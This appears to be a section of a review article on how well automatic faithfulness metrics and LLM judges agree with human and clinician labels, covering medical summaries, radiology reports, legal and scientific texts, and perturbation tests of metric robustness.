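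Agreement also depends on how people produce the labels. For *Refusing the Impossible*, the researchers first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every response on which they and the judge disagreed. This probably corrected some human mistakes, but it could only raise agreement, because they didn't re-examine responses on which they and the judge had made the same mistake. The paper doesn't report the initial agreement, but if it had been 120 of the 138 responses, changing 10 human labels to match the judge's would have raised it from 87% to 94%.

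*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a cleaner design to check Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge of invented claims about users. One independent annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's label, its reasoning or the name of the model that made the claim. Because there was only one annotator, the judge's agreement with a human can't be compared with agreement between humans.

Some tasks are also easier to judge than others. Refusals are usually easy to recognise, and the judge in the code study identified all of them. It had more trouble when a model used a real software package but invented one of its functions. When the judge and the researchers both called a response a hallucination, they agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. The 94% figure therefore applies to the broad outcome and would be a poor guide to finer distinctions.

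Researchers can also fit a judge's prompt to the labels they use to test it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing this with some of the newest judges in any published comparison. They had nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Some of the facts were deliberately false, and the models were supposed to report them anyway.

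The researchers scored 540 outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, they repeatedly adjusted the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to their own. They tested five judges with the final prompt on those outputs and on 108 new ones. The table gives weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | 540 outputs used for tuning | 108 new outputs |
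|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek's agreement dropped sharply on the new outputs, probably because the researchers had fitted the prompt to its particular mistakes. The other judges' agreement held steady, which is good evidence that a strong model can apply a well-specified criterion to new texts of the same kind. But the researchers had chosen both samples to cover a wide range of faithfulness scores, whereas the better models averaged more than 4.8 out of 5 in the full dataset. A narrower range of scores tends to lower measured agreement (range restriction), so these figures may overstate agreement on ordinary output.

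Even a judge that agrees well with people can distort an experiment. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful when the facts they receive are false. False facts lowered faithfulness by 0.05 points on the five-point scale when Kimi K3 was the judge, and by 0.18 when DeepSeek was. On the outputs that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than the annotators' by 0.35 points when the facts were true, but by only 0.16 when they were false. This difference of 0.19 points is nearly four times the effect measured with Kimi, so the judge's bias alone could have produced that effect.

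## Comparisons with clinicians and other specialists

A careful reader can check a news summary against its article, but checking a summary of a hospital stay also takes medical knowledge. Clinicians' time is expensive, so validation studies on specialist text tend to be small. In these studies, agreement between metrics and specialists ranges from almost none to nearly as high as agreement among the specialists themselves. The level of agreement depends largely on whether the specialists judged hallucination or overall quality, and on how much material the metric had to check at once.

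### Six clinicians and 29 hospital stays

The most detailed of these studies is *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023). A "hospital course" is the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a patient's stay. The researchers fine-tuned Longformer, a model from 2020, to write these passages from a New York hospital's records. Longformer is far weaker than current models, which may make a different mix of errors.

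The sources were much longer than news articles. Notes for the annotated cases averaged about 11,700 tokens, and those in the hospital's wider dataset averaged more than 18,000. All the patients in the test had HIV, and such patients typically have several other conditions.

Two attending physicians, three residents and a fellow labelled 29 summaries, which contained 245 sentences. The researchers had already highlighted about 27 items in each summary, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a follow-up plan. For each item, a clinician searched the notes and chose one of four labels:

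- Not in notes: the record doesn't mention the item.
- Incorrect: the record mentions the item, but the summary gets a detail wrong.
- Missing: the summary leaves out a detail, which could mislead a reader.
- No visible mistake.

The clinicians found mistakes in 18% of the items. About 11% of all items were incorrect, 4% were not in the notes and 3% lacked an important detail. A sentence's human score is the share of its items with any of these mistakes, so misleading omissions count against a summary here, unlike in most studies of hallucination.

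Among the metrics without medical training, BARTScore had the highest Pearson correlation with the clinicians' labels, at 0.54. CTC, which estimates how many of a summary's words are fake, reached 0.51, and the entailment metric SummaC reached 0.45. Adams and colleagues describe the agreement as good in their abstract but as poor in their introduction. A correlation of 0.5 on 245 sentences has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.59. The real uncertainty is greater because the sentences come from only 29 summaries, and errors about the same patient may be related.

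The metrics worked better when given less source text. The researchers tested 42 versions of the metrics with different amounts of text. The average correlation was highest, at 0.46, when each summary sentence was paired with only about one matching sentence from the notes. When the metrics received as much of the record as they could process, the results varied most, and the worst version had a correlation of −0.17.

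However, short passages can make an outdated claim look correct. If a summary reports an old laboratory result as current, the matching sentence in the notes seems to confirm it. Only the later notes show that the result is out of date.

Invented items were the easiest errors to detect, since they often contain words that aren't in the notes. The share of copied words in a sentence, a very simple measure, correlated at 0.39 with invented items, 0.25 with incorrect ones and 0.02 with missing details. The more complex metrics also did poorly on missing details. These estimates are rough, because there were only about 30 invented items and 27 with missing details. But since the two kinds of error were about equally rare, rarity can't explain why missing details were so much harder to detect.

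### Why medical training seemed to make metrics worse

Adams and colleagues expected metrics to improve with exposure to clinical text. They fine-tuned some versions on hospital records, and some of these started from a model pretrained on medical text. The table shows the Pearson correlations with the clinicians' labels.

| Version | Average of three metrics, all sentences | BARTScore, all sentences | BARTScore, least copied quarter |
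|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on hospital records | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Also pretrained on medical text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Medical training slightly lowered the metrics' overall correlations with the clinicians' labels but raised them on the sentences that copied least from the notes. This is probably because Longformer copied so much. About 95% of the words in its summaries came from the notes, compared with 88% in clinicians' summaries, and it copied much longer passages. For such a model, copying is a good sign that a sentence is faithful, and the metrics without medical training relied on it more. The share of copied words alone had a correlation of 0.46 with the clinicians' labels, about the same as SummaC.

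The medical metrics were trained on clinicians' summaries, which reword more. They therefore relied less on copying, which made them somewhat less accurate on Longformer's output but more accurate on sentences in new words. The last column probably matters more to a developer whose model paraphrases freely, but it is based on only about 61 sentences, and the 95% intervals for 0.30 and 0.43 overlap widely.

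Copied text can also be wrong. In one summary, Longformer copied the phrase "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note. The patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge, and the clinician marked the phrase as a critical error.

Combining metrics helped a little. The best of 255 combinations had a correlation of 0.58, but the researchers found it by trying all of them on the same 245 sentences.

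### When clinicians judge hallucination or accuracy

In a pilot study in Moscow, agreement between automatic metrics and experts depended heavily on what was being judged. Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, had six open models summarise 30 patient records for radiologists who were about to interpret an abdominal scan. Experts rated each of the 180 summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance and four other qualities, and marked whether it contained a hallucination.

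The researchers also compared each summary with a clinician's reference, using six similarity scores, including ROUGE and BERTScore. The scores had Spearman correlations of 0.44 to 0.57 with the experts' relevance ratings but only 0.10 to 0.23 with their hallucination labels. A summary can cover everything in the reference and still get one number wrong. In one case, a model changed a patient's temperature from 36.6 °C to 39.0 °C.

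Yes-or-no labels limit how high a Spearman correlation can go, but this explains little of the gap. The experts' average scores imply that about 29% of the summaries contained a hallucination. A metric that perfectly separated these summaries from the rest would have a correlation of 0.78. The best result, BERTScore's 0.23, is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.65.

Vasilev and colleagues also tried two open models as LLM judges. Experts found nine hallucinations in the summaries by one of the six models, and each judge caught two. The judges may have detected some of the others but scored them under the wrong category. One summary described a patient's age as "not specified" when the record gave it as 77. The judge identified this error in its comment but lowered the grammar score instead of the hallucination score. Both judges were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, so these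 results are weak evidence about the best current models.

LLM judges did much better on shorter, more structured material. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 7,031 questions about medical images. A model answers each question by describing the image, recalling relevant medical knowledge and reasoning to an answer. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, compares each step with a reference version. Two annotators with medical backgrounds labelled a 10% sample, and the table shows how well they agreed with each other and with the judge.

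| Label | Cohen's kappa, two humans | Cohen's kappa, human and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hallucination in image description | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination in recalled knowledge | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination in reasoning | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The judge agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, partly because its task was easy. It compared one short passage with another, whereas the clinicians in the hospital-course study had to search a whole record. The reference passages are a weakness of the benchmark, because another Qwen model wrote them and the same judge checked only that they were complete and consistent with the correct answer. A reference could therefore reach the right answer through a false statement about the image, and the judge would then penalise a model that described the image correctly.

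A second success, VeriFact, was tested on the same kind of text as the hospital-course study. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes how the system splits a hospital-course summary into statements, retrieves relevant facts from the patient's record for each statement and asks an LLM whether those facts support it. Three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from 100 patients. VeriFact agreed with their combined labels on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single facts. Its agreement improved as it retrieved more facts, whereas the older metrics did best with very short passages. This may be because a more capable model can use the extra context.

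The 92.7% is a raw percentage, so it can't be compared directly with a kappa from another study. The clinicians' agreement with each other ranged from 66.6% on sentences written by people to 88.5% on single facts from machine-written summaries.

Evaluators of answers to patients usually have to judge whether a statement is true, since there may be no source document to check it against. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases. Three physicians who specialise in these diseases rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5. They rated GPT-4's answers highest, so the researchers used those as references and tested the metrics on the other 150.

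| Metric or judge | Spearman correlation with physicians |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.73 |
| Four open models as judges | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 |
| BLEU | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 |
| METEOR | 0.24 |

The gap between GPT-4 and BERTScore is too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.68 to 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.26 to 0.53 for BERTScore. Noisy ratings don't explain the low correlations either. A single physician's ratings had a reliability of 0.85, so the average of three has a reliability of about 0.95, and a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.97 with that average.

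However, GPT-4 had an advantage because it was comparing other models' answers with its own, and its own phrasing and emphasis may have been easier for it to match. Agreement with the physicians was lower when the judges had no reference answer, which suggests that the judges relied on the references for some of the medical knowledge.

### When clinicians judge the whole text

Tumour boards are regular hospital meetings where specialists discuss how to treat cancer patients. Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, collected about 13,000 expert judgements of AI-written case summaries and treatment recommendations. Oncologists rated factual accuracy separately from completeness and overall quality. The table shows the Spearman correlations between their ratings of case descriptions and those of a GPT judge that scored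 the same criteria.

| Cases | Completeness | Factual accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several cancers, hospitals across the US | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Breast and lung cancer, regional US centre | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Chest cancers, Stanford | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Skin cancer, Essen | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Asking specifically about factual accuracy didn't produce consistently better agreement. One reason is that the ratings varied little. At the regional centre, 13 oncologists with different standards gave the overall ratings, 91% of which were 4 or 5. The judge's correlation with individual oncologists ranged from −0.09, for one who rated 392 descriptions, to 0.44, for one who rated only eight. Another oncologist gave every description the same rating, so the correlation was undefined.

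Agreement was much better on a task with a clearer right answer. A model had to predict the tumour board's recommendation, and experts compared its prediction with the actual decision. The judge's correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 at the regional centre, 0.31 in Essen and about 0.7 in a third dataset, from the University of Washington.

The judge disagreed sharply with the oncologists on lists of treatment options. For the mixed US cases, it gave Gemini's options an average of 4.3 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while the oncologists gave them 2.1. Across all four models, the correlation between the judge's and the oncologists' scores was only 0.05. The oncologists' complaints included unsuitable or harmful treatments and wrong links to publications. A judge needs up-to-date knowledge of cancer treatment, as well as the patient's notes, to detect such errors.

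Yim and colleagues also had experts grade descriptions fact by fact, the task that claim-splitting metrics are meant to automate. The share of correct facts had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the experts' own accuracy ratings in one dataset and 0.75 in another. So even a metric that checked every fact as well as a person could not fully reproduce the ratings, because the experts didn't weight every fact equally. The fact-level scores and the ratings differed more on coverage. The GPT descriptions of the mixed US cases scored only 46% for covering the facts in the reference, but oncologists gave them an average of 3.6 out of 5.

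A reference is only one expert's version of a good summary. In one example from the regional centre, an oncologist's summary recorded a lung biopsy from the right upper lobe, while Gemini's placed the tumour in the left upper lobe. The same oncologist gave Gemini's summary 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Either the reference contains an error or the oncologist missed one in Gemini's summary. In both cases, a metric that detected the contradiction would disagree with the oncologist's rating.

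Earlier work found similar problems with references. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Summarization*, asked ten physicians to compare GPT-4's summaries with ones written by medical experts. They preferred GPT-4's summary 36% of the time and the expert's 19%, and otherwise had no preference. One expert wrongly listed a urinary tract infection, which GPT-4 correctly left out. A metric based on similarity to the expert's summary would lower GPT-4's score for that omission. The study's metrics correlated with the physicians' preferences at only about 0.2.

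Comparing a summary with the patient's record avoids this problem, but a faithful summary isn't necessarily a good one. Yim and colleagues tested a metric that splits text into claims and can check each one against either the reference or the full record. For MedGemma's treatment recommendations in Essen, the record-based version scored 0.61 because most of the claims appeared somewhere in the patient's notes. The reference-based version scored 0.17 because few of them matched what the tumour board recommended. The record-based scores had almost no correlation with the experts' overall ratings, so they were a poor guide to quality here. This doesn't show that the metric is bad at finding hallucinations, because the experts hadn't rated those separately.

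Automatic judges can agree with clinicians on overall quality if the criteria are specific enough. Genovese and colleagues describe a judge that scored summaries of patient records on nine defined qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Its intraclass correlation with clinicians, which measures how closely the actual scores match, was 0.82. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for the physicians.

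### Counting errors in radiology reports

Radiology has some of the most specific expert labels, because radiologists can count the errors in a report. In the standard dataset, ReXVal, six radiologists counted errors in 200 reports for 50 chest X-ray examinations. These are real reports on other patients, not AI-generated ones, and were chosen because they scored as similar to the correct report on a metric. They therefore contain many false statements about the X-ray in question, but not necessarily the kind that a current model would make.

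Researchers have developed several metrics around this dataset. RadCliQ combines older metrics to predict the number of errors. GREEN uses a language model to count clinically significant errors in six categories. CRIMSON also accounts for the patient's age and the reason for the X-ray, and weights errors by severity.

Published correlations for the same metric differ a lot. *RadReason* (2025) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.64 between GREEN and the radiologists on ReXVal, and 0.73 for its own metric. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, found only 0.40 for GREEN when they compared reports on the same X-ray. Pooling all 200 reports can inflate a correlation, because longer reports contain more errors. Report length alone had a Kendall correlation of 0.55 with the radiologists' pooled error counts. The 0.40 covers only false findings and omissions, so it isn't perfectly comparable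 with the 0.64.

The table shows how often each metric identified which of two reports on the same X-ray had fewer errors, leaving out pairs it scored equally. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the Kendall correlation for both kinds of error together.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 78% | 69% | 0.48 |
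| GREEN | 71% | 69% | 0.40 |
| RadFact (entailment by a language model) | 77% | 56% | 0.36 |
| RadRef | 70% | 70% | 0.35 |
| RadGraph-F1 (matching of clinical terms) | 67% | 50% | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 56% | 55% | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 46% | 52% | 0.00 |

RadFact was among the best metrics for false findings but was not significantly better than chance for omissions. ROUGE-L was not useful for either.

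RadRef uses the X-ray instead of a reference report. A vision model estimates the probability of each of 69 possible findings, and the metric compares these estimates with the report. It can therefore detect a problem that the reference also missed, which no comparison of two reports can do. But its scores were tied for 38% of the pairs, and the table leaves those out.

Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists label 100 AI-generated reports. In rankings of reports on the same X-ray by omissions, RadRef's Kendall correlation with the radiologists was 0.30. The radiologists' correlation with each other was only 0.39, so even specialists looking at the same image often disagree about what a report should have mentioned.

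All of these comparisons use little data. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) lists another expert-labelled set, RadEvalX, with 100 pairs of reports. A dataset with artificial errors has 5,416 pairs, but no radiologist counted the errors in them.

Another recent metric, *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), agreed more closely with radiologists. It uses a language model to extract findings from both reports, match them and grade each difference. With an open 31-billion-parameter model as the judge, the metric agreed with radiologists on ReXVal about as well as they agreed with each other. When radiologists audited its decisions on 60 examinations, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. That figure doesn't include errors the metric missed.

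### Scientific and legal texts

Expert labels for scientific summaries show a similar pattern. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) checked summaries of cancer research against the papers' titles and abstracts. Five language models voted on whether the source supported each fact, and clinical experts labelled a sample of 631 facts. Several of the researchers work for the drug company Pfizer.

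The kappa between the panel of models and the panel of experts was 0.67, higher than the 0.43 between individual experts. This is partly because a panel's labels are less noisy than one person's. The researchers also chose the best voting rule, which required four of the five models to accept a fact, on the same data. Some of the facts contained deliberate errors inserted by GPT-4o, which may have been easier to judge than natural ones. The study counted facts that the experts marked as partly correct as correct, a more lenient standard than the conjunctive rule.

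The experts agreed much less about relevance. When they ranked three summaries of the same abstract, their kappa with each other was 0.11, and their kappa with the models was 0.16. A low correlation with experts' overall preferences may therefore mean that the experts don't share a clear standard.

BenGER compares metrics with human grades for solutions to German legal problems. These grades reflect the quality of the whole solution, so they can't show how well a metric detects hallucinations. ExpertQA is more relevant because it tests whether evidence supports claims in fields such as law and medicine. The leading detectors had a balanced accuracy of only about 60% on it.

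### Omissions, context and severity

Specialist vocabulary causes some disagreements between metrics and experts that are rare in news summaries. "Rocephin" is a brand name for the antibiotic ceftriaxone, so a summary can use one name and the notes the other without any error. A metric that counts shared words counts the two names as a mismatch. Conversely, a summary that describes a patient as "afebrile" (without fever) contradicts a note of a high temperature, but only a reader who knows the word will see the conflict.

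Genovese and colleagues report that VeriFact often labelled clinicians' statements as unsupported because the clinicians had mentioned details that were not in the record. Stenzl and colleagues saw a similar pattern in plain-language summaries of research, where the models rejected about 40% of the facts in human-written summaries, compared with 10% in AI-generated ones. The human authors had probably added explanations for lay readers. Such additions are strictly extrinsic hallucinations, but many experts would consider them good writing.

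The order of events matters more in a medical record than in most news stories. One hospital-course summary said the patient was on day 2 of 9 of treatment for pneumonia. This may have been true at the time of the original note, but in a discharge summary it leaves the reader unsure when the treatment ends. Another summary linked azithromycin to preventing an infection, when the doctors had prescribed it for a suspected infection. The drug and the preventive treatment both appeared in the notes, so a metric that matches terms would count both as supported.

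Most hallucination metrics miss omissions because they check only the statements a text contains. For example, one summary stated that a patient had walked independently but did not mention that the patient needed a walker. A metric can instead check whether the summary includes each statement in the source, but a good summary leaves out most of a long record, so the metric would also have to distinguish the omissions that matter from those that don't.

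Omissions are also harder for LLM judges to assess. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five open models and three clinicians judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the clinicians' labels 95% of the time for inappropriate or incorrect content, but only 68% of the time for missing content. Serious problems were rare in these answers, so the 95% may overstate how well the models detect them.

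Finally, clinicians care about the consequences of errors. In the hospital-course study, they called an error critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment. They rated 57% of the incorrect details and 37% of the missing ones as critical, usually for reasons specific to the patient. The study's correlations did not account for severity, so a trivial error in a sentence counted as much as a dangerous one.

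The same omission can be harmless in one report and critical in another. If a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, a report that omits "no pulmonary embolism" fails to answer the doctor's question. If the scan was for an unrelated problem, leaving it out may not matter. Corbière and colleagues therefore grade each finding in light of the reason for the scan.

Specialists may consider an error minor even if it was designed to be serious. To test metrics on CT reports, Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite reports and insert errors meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists, who didn't know which errors had been inserted, logged 1,582 errors in 300 reports and rated only 29% of those errors as significant. A benchmark that counted every inserted error as significant would have labelled many reports as seriously wrong when radiologists considered the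 errors minor.

Metrics agree better with radiologists about serious errors than about minor ones. *RadEval* (2025) found that GREEN, BERTScore and BLEU tracked the number of significant errors in reports on the same examination, but no metric tracked the number of insignificant errors. *CRIMSON* (2026) correlated most strongly with radiologists' counts of significant errors when it weighted errors by severity. However, developers have little information for setting such weights. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that ReXVal records how many errors the radiologists considered significant but not why.

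## Controlled tests of what the metrics respond to

A measure can correlate with human labels without detecting any errors, as the length of radiology reports does. Researchers can test what a metric responds to by rewording a summary without changing its facts, or by adding or correcting an error and changing nothing else. A metric that detects errors should give about the same score after rewording, a lower one after a new error and a higher one after a correction.

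Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, describe an extreme example in which every response in a dialogue test is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would then agree very well with human ratings. They call a property like grammatical correctness a spurious correlate, meaning that it correlates with human ratings in the available data but not in a set of texts built to separate the property from the ratings.

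### Copying as a shortcut

Copying is the best-documented spurious correlate in summarisation. Researchers measure it using coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source, and density, the average length of the copied passages.

Copying makes errors less likely. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted training examples into four groups by coverage and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group. Crowd workers rated as faithful 72% of the headlines from the model that copied least and 89% of those from the model that copied most. For summaries of how-to articles, the figures were 68% and 91%.

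A metric that mostly measures copying will therefore agree with people fairly well. It will fail when a faithful summary uses new words or an unfaithful one contains copied text, such as the outdated phrases that Adams and colleagues found in hospital summaries.

Durmus and colleagues tested two metrics, FactCC and DAE, on SummEval's labelled news summaries. Both correlated more strongly with density, a measure of how much a summary copies long stretches of its source, than with human scores. DAE's correlation was 0.76 with density and 0.38 with human scores, while FactCC's was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human scores. Part of the gap may arise because density is measured exactly while human ratings are coarse. But density alone matched the human scores about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC.

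They then checked how often each measure identified the more faithful of two summarisation systems. The last column covers only systems that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 and that copied relatively little, as the best systems of the time did.

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
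| New metric, trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

These faithful systems are similar to one another, so they are harder for any metric to rank. That alone would push accuracy towards 50%, the level of random guessing. DAE and FactCC instead fell to about the same level as density, as we would expect if they mostly track copying.

The new metric supports this explanation. Durmus and colleagues trained a classifier on FactCC's data and added a component to predict density from the classifier's internal representation. They reversed the training signal from that component, so the classifier learned a representation from which density was hard to predict. This step raised the share of pairs in the last column that the classifier ranked correctly from 28% to 59%, which is still not much better than guessing.

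### Summaries that surface features misjudge

To see whether newer metrics have the same weakness, Ramprasad and Wallace tested QuestEval, SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini), mostly on summaries and answers written by LLMs.

They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. These included the overlap in word pairs and names, the share of new words and how much shorter the summary was than its source. They used its predictions on new texts to sort them into three groups:

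- Easy: the network was right and fairly confident.
- Medium: the network was unsure, whether right or wrong.
- Hard: the network was fairly confident but wrong.

Every metric had its highest AUC on the easy texts and did worse on the hard ones. The AUCs of QuestEval and SummaC dropped sharply even on the medium texts, where those of the specialised models and the LLM judge declined less.

This doesn't prove that the metrics rely on surface features, because mistakes in the human labels would also tend to end up in the hard group. For example, if annotators wrongly reject a faithful summary that closely follows its source, the network will probably accept it and be marked wrong, just as a perfect metric would. The editing experiments are better evidence because they compare versions of the same summary.

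### Corrections and harmless rewording

For these experiments, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had labelled as inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model edit summaries in ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences or using synonyms.

QuestEval and SummaC barely responded to the real corrections. SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after these edits than after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite used negation. In one example, the original sentence was "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day", and the rewrite said that the author "did not realize" the test was not on that day.

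The LLM judge did best. It consistently scored the corrected summaries higher and changed little after harmless edits, although negation affected it slightly.

One of the edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary without correcting the summary's error. Most metrics' scores rose, often by as much as after a real correction. Ramprasad and Wallace count this as a flaw because the error remains. But a metric that averages over sentences will always behave this way. If one of two sentences is supported, adding a third, supported sentence raises the average from 0.50 to 0.67. This is a flaw if the score should follow the conjunctive rule, which requires all the content to be supported, but not if it should reflect the share of supported content.

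### Raising scores with empty sentences

Adding text with no factual content to summaries is a clearer test. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". They added this phrase to summaries and, in a separate test, added a sentence claiming that the summary agreed with the document.

The table shows four examples that they picked to illustrate the effect.

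| Metric | Summary alone | Added phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Adding a phrase raised these four metrics' scores by an average of 0.10 to 0.15 across the whole test, about as much as correcting real errors. The increase was often larger than that from replacing a small summarisation model with a much better one such as GPT-4. A developer could therefore improve a model's leaderboard rank without making its summaries any more accurate. The LLM judge's scores hardly changed with the added phrase.

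In the MiniCheck and UniEval examples, the combined score is the average of the other two. Each metric scores the empty phrase as almost perfectly supported, so averaging raises the combined score above that of the bad sentence. Using the lowest sentence score instead would leave the MiniCheck example at 0.005, but *TRUE* found that this method also rejects more good texts.

### Long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the harmless edits on human-written summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, too long for most metrics, so the researchers scored each summary sentence against only the source passages most similar to it. They then took each sentence's highest score and averaged these across the summary,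 as SummaC does.

The legal summaries were the least stable. The table shows average scores for five of the seven edits, all of which GPT-4o wrote.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
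| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC, untrained version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Scores from AlignScore and the trained version of SummaC fell by more than a quarter when GPT-4o paraphrased a summary. MiniCheck and UniEval scores were much steadier, apart from a steep drop after negation.

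However, many of the negated summaries were probably wrong. GPT-4o was supposed to introduce negations without changing the meaning, but an entailment model judged that 54% to 68% of the resulting sentences contradicted the original summary. For the other edits, the figure was at most about 5%. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a negated sentence can look contradictory in isolation even if the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in one of their examples, the edit changed a statement that certain models learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not.

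The low scores from MiniCheck and UniEval may therefore be partly correct, and the metrics that didn't react may have missed real errors. On the scientific summaries, negation lowered UniEval's average from 0.73 to 0.32 but AlignScore's only from 0.21 to 0.20.

Scores also depended on how much of the source the metric received. AlignScore gave the original legal summaries an average score of 0.36 when it compared each summary sentence with single source sentences, and 0.64 when it also had the two sentences on either side. The study had no human labels, so it measured the stability of scores and not their accuracy, and a metric that gave every text the same score would pass all seven tests.

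### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

LLM judges handled rewording and empty phrases well, but their world knowledge can interfere with judging faithfulness when the source is outdated, fictional or wrong.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether a claim's truth affects its score, using claims from Wikipedia and false versions of the same claims, each with a document that supported it. When the document was true, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one 0.2% of the time. When the document was false, it scored the true but unsupported claim higher 3.1% of the time, which is still rare but about 15 times as often.

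Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects on a related task, where a judge compares an answer with a reference answer. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and checked whether 13 judges still followed it. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either a plausible alternative, Jens Lehmann, or someone who was not a footballer. The table shows accuracy on science questions before and after the replacement.

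| Judge | Unrelated replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The largest losses came from judges rejecting answers that matched the replacement exactly.

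Lee and colleagues also replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which shows that the judges could follow an altered reference when it matched their own answer. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but in its own results GPT-5's accuracy did not fall by more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, which suggests otherwise. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B was much better than the ordinary one.

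A comparison with human labels suggests that older judges have the same problem. *Task Matters* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. When the researchers read the cases where GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed, they found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge. They warn that stronger models may do this more, but they base the warning on how GPT-5.2 answered questions, not on how it judged answers.

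### Detectors that read internal states

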